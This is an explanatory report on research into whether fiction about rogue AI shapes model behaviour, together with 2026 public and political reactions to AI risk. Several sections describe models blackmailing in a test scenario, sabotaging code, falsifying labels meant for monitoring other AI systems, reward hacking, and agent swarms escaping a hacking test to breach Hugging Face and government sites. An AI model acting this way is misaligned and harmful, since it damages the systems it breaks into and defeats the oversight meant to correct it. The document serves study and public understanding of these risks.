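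The test was also written to be memorable. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers. The scenario has an affair, a deadline and a single way out, like a thriller, and a model that has learned to continue thrillers may simply have continued this one. That makes the test a poor guide to how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. This explanation is not entirely reassuring, though, because a real emergency can also resemble a thriller.

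Some of the bad behaviour researchers find does not resemble a film. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring other AI systems. Some of this may come from reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which reward hacking led to much broader misbehaviour. Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in chats but not in tasks where it acted on its own.

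In that study, the broader misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between reward hacking and being bad. The misbehaviour began with the rewards, but what the model had read about cheating seems to have determined how far it spread. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans guessed that most sophisticated behaviour in these models comes from the models acting as characters learned from text. He thought reward hacking might be an exception, a drive to maximise rewards that doesn't fully belong to the assistant character.

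### How easily later training wins

OpenAI published its own test of the hypothesis, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, in March 2026. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers add selected documents. The effects of these documents tended to fade after training in step-by-step reasoning, and there was no clear improvement on more realistic tasks. In most of the settings OpenAI tried, documents about misaligned AI improved behaviour as much as documents about well-behaved AI did. This counts against the idea that models imitate whatever behaviour their training data describes, and suggests that documents about either kind of AI may help later training to work.

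*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used models of up to 110 billion parameters and an invented world, so that nothing the models had already read would interfere. In that world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fair rules or by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair choice was no longer the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated the process but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. This time the model followed the charter 13 percent of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often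 as before.

The setting is artificial, and companies may have better methods than the ones Baines and colleagues could copy. But if a few examples can undo the effect of training on a large body of text, a company worried about stories of killer computers in its training data has an easy way to counteract them. A few careless rewards could then undo the effect of good stories just as quickly. OpenAI has reported more encouraging results from later training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding good behaviour in realistic scenarios improved it in areas they had not trained on, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

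### Filtering, better stories or silence

A company that takes the hypothesis seriously can filter its training text, but a model that has never read about misalignment would be little use to a safety researcher or to an official asking about the risks. Filtering also added little in Tice and colleagues' experiment. When the training text included good examples, removing the rest of the AI text lowered the rate of bad choices after post-training from about 9 percent to 7.

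Adding good examples worked better and had smaller drawbacks. It lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, and the company could do it near the end of pretraining without starting again. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) went further in *Model Spec Midtraining*, adding documents that discuss the values a developer wants. Two models given different documents and then identical training ended up with different values. None of these methods has prevented every kind of misbehaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that theirs would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

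The remaining option is for people to write less about dangerous AI. This resembles the low-profile argument of 2017, except that the aim is to keep the ideas from the AI itself. AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, rejects this option in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It argues that one more story is "a drop in the ocean" beside everything else a model reads, and that companies should clean their data if the problem turns out to be real. The group has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of documents to pretraining, the equivalent of roughly 40,000 novels, and even that many bad examples did little harm when spread throughout training. A famous story does add more to the training data than its own text, because people summarise, review and joke about it for decades.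 The best example is *The Terminator*, which can no longer be withdrawn.

Some readers of Turner's post worried about how people would use it. One expected critics to turn it into a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against people who warn about AI, by claiming that their speculation is the real problem. Another suggested, as a milder precaution, that websites discussing misalignment try to block the programs that collect training text. Human readers could still see the discussion, though no blocking method is foolproof.

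On this evidence, asking people to stop warning the public would do more harm than good. Voters, officials and future researchers would lose information they can't easily get elsewhere, while the benefit to AI systems would be small and uncertain. Companies choose the training data and rewards for their models, so they can correct for a frightening novel much more easily than the public can make up for a warning that nobody published.

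## Rogue agents, new films and "Super Intelligence" in 2026

In March 2026 a documentary shown in American cinemas presented warnings about AI and featured the heads of the leading laboratories on camera. Over the summer the public learned that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the computers of real organisations. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. By the end of that month President Trump had dismissed the warnings, agreed to talks with China about AI, signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies and told his officials to call the technology "Super Intelligence".

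### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened on 27 March. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, began work on it shortly before he became a father, and appears in it as an ordinary person trying to understand the world his child will inherit. WTOP reports that in 2023 the producer Ted Tremper emailed more than 80 industry leaders and got six replies. Those six helped him reach the others, and the team eventually interviewed more than 40 people on camera, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

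The film presents conflicting forecasts without choosing one. Some of the people in it expect great medical advances. In a clip played by Shapira, a podcaster who calls himself a doomer, Yudkowsky tells Roher that he fears the "abrupt extermination" of humanity. Roher came to believe in both outcomes at once and thinks people can still steer between them, which is what he means by "apocaloptimist".

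Tristan Harris, who appears in the film and co-founded the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, hoped the film would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change. He wanted to reach people in Kentucky, Louisiana and Kansas who knew AI only as a helpful chatbot. He told WTOP that if 99 percent of people understood the basics, they would say it didn't sound good. Tremper was pleased that his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, had followed the film.

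Shapira was less sure that understanding would be enough. He told Harris and Tremper that many people agree with such warnings, call the world crazy and then let the matter drop. The film's campaign tries to solve this problem of salience with a discussion guide, a movement to join and seven principles. The principles, listed on the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* page, cover product testing, legal liability, chatbots that imitate people, jobs, privacy, international limits and the concentration of power, but none mentions extinction. This is close to what Trippenbach and colleagues recommended after their experiment on campaign messages, and it helps explain why the campaign's allies include a children's advocacy group, a hawkish foreign policy think tank and an association of Buddhists as well as the Center for AI Safety.

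The film's effects are much harder to document than its makers' hopes. Shapira puts the audience of *The Social Dilemma*, an earlier Netflix documentary featuring Harris, at 100 million, but there seems to be no comparable figure for *The AI Doc*, which later moved to the streaming service Peacock. No official seems to have credited it with influencing a decision, even as loosely as Biden's deputy chief of staff credited *Mission: Impossible*. By the time Roher and Harris discussed the film on Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) in October, AI agents had carried out several real attacks, and the interview was partly about them. The film may have benefited from this news more than it prepared people for it.

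### Agents that broke into real systems

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. At first, neither company knew what had happened. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked.

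According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), Anthropic also reported that since April, three of its models had broken into real organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. One of them published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, AP reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government data portal.

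Journalists often borrowed the language of films. "Rogue" became the usual word, and in September Nadworny and colleagues opened a radio discussion of killer AI in cinema by saying that those works of fiction "feel more real than ever". The comparison is partly right, because the agents ignored limits set by people and worked together in ways nobody had planned. But "rogue" suggests a machine that has turned on its makers, and METR found nothing like Skynet's fear of people or the resentment of Čapek's robots. The agents' behaviour, with hundreds of them looking for a better way to understand their score, was much closer to the technical argument. The word also makes it easy to overlook the engineers who ran hacking tests without a secure barrier.

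The incidents left logs, victims and a list of compromised machines. This made them more useful to officials than earlier warnings, because officials had evidence to inspect, as they did with the vulnerable computers behind *WarGames*.

### A call to slow down, and Trump's reply

In early September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he thought AI might be on course to wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

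On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately but left the other two proposals until others agreed. Altman and Musk both endorsed the essay. No leading laboratory had stopped in response to the 2023 pause letter, but this time Altman promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too.

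Trump first responded with scorn. Axios reported his view in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026). He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax". According to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), he dismissed the idea that AI could take over the world and insisted that the United States could not let China lead. Like his advisers in 2025, he mocked the danger of AI while proclaiming its power.

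Development did slow somewhat without him. By 25 September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits people set for it in internal tests. But the industry as a whole did not stop, and by November reviewers were discussing a newer model from Anthropic itself.

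### What Americans told pollsters

The longest-running measure of public awareness comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch campaign group that tested news items on viewers in 2023. The group asks people to list, in order of probability, three events they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. Anyone who lists AI, robots or computers counts as aware of the risk, but an answer such as "technology" does not qualify. The question doesn't mention AI, so it measures whether people think of it unprompted.

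In December 2022, 7 percent of participants named AI. The share rose to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in December 2025. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, online by the end of August 2026, gives the latest figure in its title ("xrisk" means existential risk). Awareness had therefore grown by more than a percentage point a month since December 2025, about as fast as in the months after ChatGPT's release and several times faster than between April 2023 and April 2024.

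For its latest survey, the Observatory recruited only 300 American adults, through a website that pays people to answer questions. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five points either way, so chance alone probably doesn't explain a ten-point rise. But people who sign up for paid surveys are not a random sample, and they may follow technology news more closely than other Americans. The Observatory admits that some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously, and its author does not consider the 34 percent figure very meaningful by itself.

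Readers of the previous survey raised other doubts with the Existential Risk Observatory. Someone can know the argument about AI and still think three other dangers are more likely. Two people can rank AI the same even if one fears it and the other thinks extinction is almost impossible. The Observatory accepted both points but doubted that they changed much. Accepting "robots" as an answer is another weakness, because someone who simply remembers *The Terminator* then counts as aware.

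The Observatory attributes the rise to faster progress in AI and to what it calls the "rogue AI summer" and its media coverage. This is a reasonable guess, but the series can't confirm it, because the Observatory published no reading between December and the summer. Both *The AI Doc* and the attack on Hugging Face fall in that gap.

Larger polls from the autumn give very different impressions of how many people fear extinction, mainly because their questions are worded differently. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a survey for ABC News and the *Washington Post* in which 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. This is close to the Observatory's figure only by coincidence, because this survey asked about extinction directly. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned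 about a potential threat to human survival, which is a much milder view than seeing a high risk.

Extinction also ranked below every other danger in the ABC survey for which figures are available. Seventy-three percent of respondents saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Hacking had been in the news all summer, but a single survey can't show whether that is why it ranked highest.

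Most people wanted AI to develop more slowly. According to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent said the pace was too fast. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55 percent thought slowing down would be good and 13 percent bad. When asked to choose, 73 percent prioritized safe and responsible development, and 23 percent prioritized keeping the United States in the lead.

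CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 adults, from the same week, which seems to contradict this. Most respondents also wanted a slowdown, but most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop development altogether. The Reuters question made people rank the two aims, while CBS let them support both. Politicians could accurately cite the two polls in support of opposite policies.

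Party differences had also begun to show. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. CBS asked different questions and found that opinions did not closely follow party. None of these figures measures how many people would change their vote over AI. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, but the polls give no reason to think that AI decided the result. Locally, the noise and electricity demands of data centres may have mattered more than the risk of extinction.

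### The accord and the talks with China

On 29 September, a little over two weeks after Amodei's essay, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

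Officials and the companies met again on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and Sputnik give the main ones:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce a timetable for technical controls that check whether models stay aligned in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.
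- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum standards for its internal controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the accord.

The accord goes further than the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, because it brings in outsiders. But it is weaker than it sounds, because a company that misses a deadline breaks no law and each company hires its own auditor. In early December none of the deadlines had passed, so there was no way to judge whether the companies would meet them.

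Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies among those the force will consult. According to *The Task Force Is Real*, from the White Rabbit Report newsletter (2026), which cites a charter obtained by Politico, the group has 120 days to report on risks, civil liberties, cybersecurity, overregulation and standards for models. Its report is therefore due in early 2027 unless it takes an extension.

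In late September, a few days before the accord, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. One expert used OpenAI's hacks to explain the channel's purpose. If agents from one country got into sensitive systems in the other, he wrote, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. An investor whom AFP consulted asked whether the text defined an "incident", which could be a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer in each country.

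The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November without publicly answering those questions. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed a human should be involved in any major military operation. This agreement is the most definite result of the talks so far, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included it.

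### The "Super Intelligence" label

Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that Trump announced the new name on 22 September, the day he addressed the United Nations. He told the delegates that the word "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. A week later, on the day of the accord, he signed an order instructing the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" wherever the law allows, and not to acknowledge the old terms.

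In the order, "Super Intelligence" means what federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives the legal definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Software that recommends films would qualify. Trump's science adviser has to propose a new definition for Congress, but until then the official term covers ordinary software, although researchers use it for a system far more capable than any human.

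The confusion has practical consequences. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban its development, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Under the administration's use of the term, both bans would also cover ordinary software such as spam filters. Officials who want to warn colleagues about a future system that could escape human control now have no official term for it.

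Critics say the name mostly helps the companies. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist who thinks developers have every interest in calling their products super or hyper, and who dismisses the term as "just marketing". Simon Coghlan, who lectures on digital ethics, objects that it exaggerates what AI can do now. Of the two beliefs that matter for safety, the label encourages the belief that AI is powerful but not the belief that it might be dangerous.

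The companies have something to gain from the change, but there is little sign that they asked for it. Trump disliked "artificial" and had also floated "supreme" and "superior" on social media, which suggests that he wanted a flattering word, not a technical one. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) presents the order as an attempt to treat AI's unpopularity as a branding problem. It also mentions that Anthropic listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risks in the prospectus for its stock market listing. That would be an odd thing to volunteer if the only aim was to flatter the product, but companies list every conceivable risk in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

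Few people outside the government have adopted the name. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that most publications have refused. VOA, the government's own international broadcaster, writes "SI" but explains that most people call it AI, and goes back to "AI" within the same article. The White House said Xi had agreed to the new wording, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling the talks the China-US AI Dialogue. Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, expects the companies to drop the name once they no longer need Trump.

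The name "artificial intelligence" was also marketing. The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026) recounts that John McCarthy, who organised the field's founding conference in 1956, chose it after first trying "automata studies", which failed to catch on.

### *Artificial* and *Cupertino*

Two dramas about the AI industry reached audiences in the autumn, and neither has a villain like Skynet. Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* is about OpenAI and stars Andrew Garfield as a scheming Sam Altman. Bogen (2026), in *We saw 'Artificial' before everyone else*, writes that Amazon MGM Studios backed the $40 million production and then shelved it because of Amazon's business ties with OpenAI. Netflix and several other studios did not pick it up, including Focus Features, which had released *The AI Doc*. The distributor Neon took the film on, and it premiered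 at the New York Film Festival in October.

The hero is Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former research director, who tries almost alone to stop what he helped to start. Bogen describes the AI in the film as an extension of its makers' ambition, without their capacity for hesitation or compassion. The danger therefore comes from the incentives of the people building the AI rather than from the machine's feelings, which brings the film closer than most earlier ones to the worry about an arms race. If Bogen is right about Amazon's motive, a commercial relationship with an AI company nearly decided what the public could watch, a kind of influence that audience studies can't detect.

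In *Cupertino*, a legal drama by Robert and Michelle King, an AI model called Bo looks like a gentle middle-aged man. Bo takes millions in Bitcoin, tries to hire a lawyer and wants its company to bring back the safety team to prevent an AI apocalypse. The show reverses the old plot by having the machine give the warning and the managers ignore it.

The A.V. Club's critic found Bo offensive. She argued that the makers of AI encourage such fear and beg politicians to regulate them, while resisting rules that would deal with the legal problems AI already causes. This combines the distraction objection with the older complaint about hype. Her article, published on 6 November, lists as far-fetched a leading model breaking out of containment and causing havoc for a business, but something very like that had happened to Hugging Face in July. Her complaint that a story about a charming machine covers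 little of the legal disputes people already have over AI is more convincing.

### What moved governments

The accord and the agreement with China came after the documentary, the hacks, the insiders' warnings and several of the polls, so the timing is consistent with any of these as a cause. The content of both measures, however, seems to respond to incidents rather than to a film about extinction. After the December meeting, the White House said that the companies' new controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which fairly describes what went wrong in July. The agreement with China is also about incidents.

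The insiders also had an influence. Amodei had asked for independent evaluators inside the companies, and two weeks later the companies promised to hire outside auditors, a milder version of the same idea. But the insiders' influence is hard to separate from that of the incidents. Amodei wrote his essay after the hacks, and the public knew of OpenAI's and Anthropic's part in them largely because the companies had disclosed it.

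Public opinion only partly explains the policy. Most people in the Reuters survey wanted federal officials to play a major part in setting safety standards, but Trump let the companies set their own. Public opinion may still have persuaded him that he had to do something five weeks before the midterm elections. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed at the White House that people needed to be confident that the technology worked as intended. Concern about public opinion explains the change of name better than it explains the accord, since a government worried about a product's reputation can rename it without making it safer.

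The evidence of influence is weakest for the films. *Artificial* premiered after Trump signed the accord, and *The AI Doc* had been out for six months without any visible response from officials. It could have had a slower effect by making viewers more willing to believe the news from Hugging Face, but nobody has tested that.

Trump and Xi also had plenty of reasons to meet that are not on this list, including trade, and AI may have been on the agenda simply because it had become important to both economies. Any account of Trump's reasons will be partly guesswork until people who were in the room in September 2026 talk as freely as Reagan's officials did about *WarGames*.

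More clearly, the attention produced demands for restraint and vows to win at the same time. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that people could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Days earlier, Trump had told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, although he also called for care and acknowledged that it had some bad elements.

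The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate prosecutions for misuse of AI and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It also absorbs the department's earlier unit for challenging state AI laws in court, so the same office is responsible for pursuing criminals who use AI and for opposing some of the rules that might restrain AI companies.

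The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports an interview in which Bessent praised the understanding on military AI and insisted that it had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks Trump felt free to approve the talks because he believed the United States was ahead. If he is right, a Chinese breakthrough could soon end them. Chan also considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Harris told Democracy Now! that the race would change once "the fear of all of us losing" became greater than each side's fear of losing to the other. In November the American government was still acting on both fears.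 On the 16th it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and three days later Trump was in Shenzhen with Xi, calling for cooperation on super intelligence.
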